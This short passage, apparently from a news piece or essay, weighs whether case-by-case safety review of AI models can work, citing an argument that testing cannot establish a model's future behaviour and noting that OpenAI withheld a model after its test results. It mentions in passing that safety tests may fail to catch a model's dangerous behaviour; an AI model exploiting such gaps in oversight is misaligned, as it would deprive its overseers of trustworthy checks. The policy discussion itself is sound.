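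Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that reviewing models one by one will fail at any speed, because nobody knows how to reliably establish what a model might do in future. They fear that dangerous development would continue with official approval. If they are right, 90 days of testing is little better than 14, and a company should wait for better methods, as Pachocki proposes. But reviewers can find some faults without a complete method. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because of its test results, even though the same tests could not have proved a better-behaved model safe.
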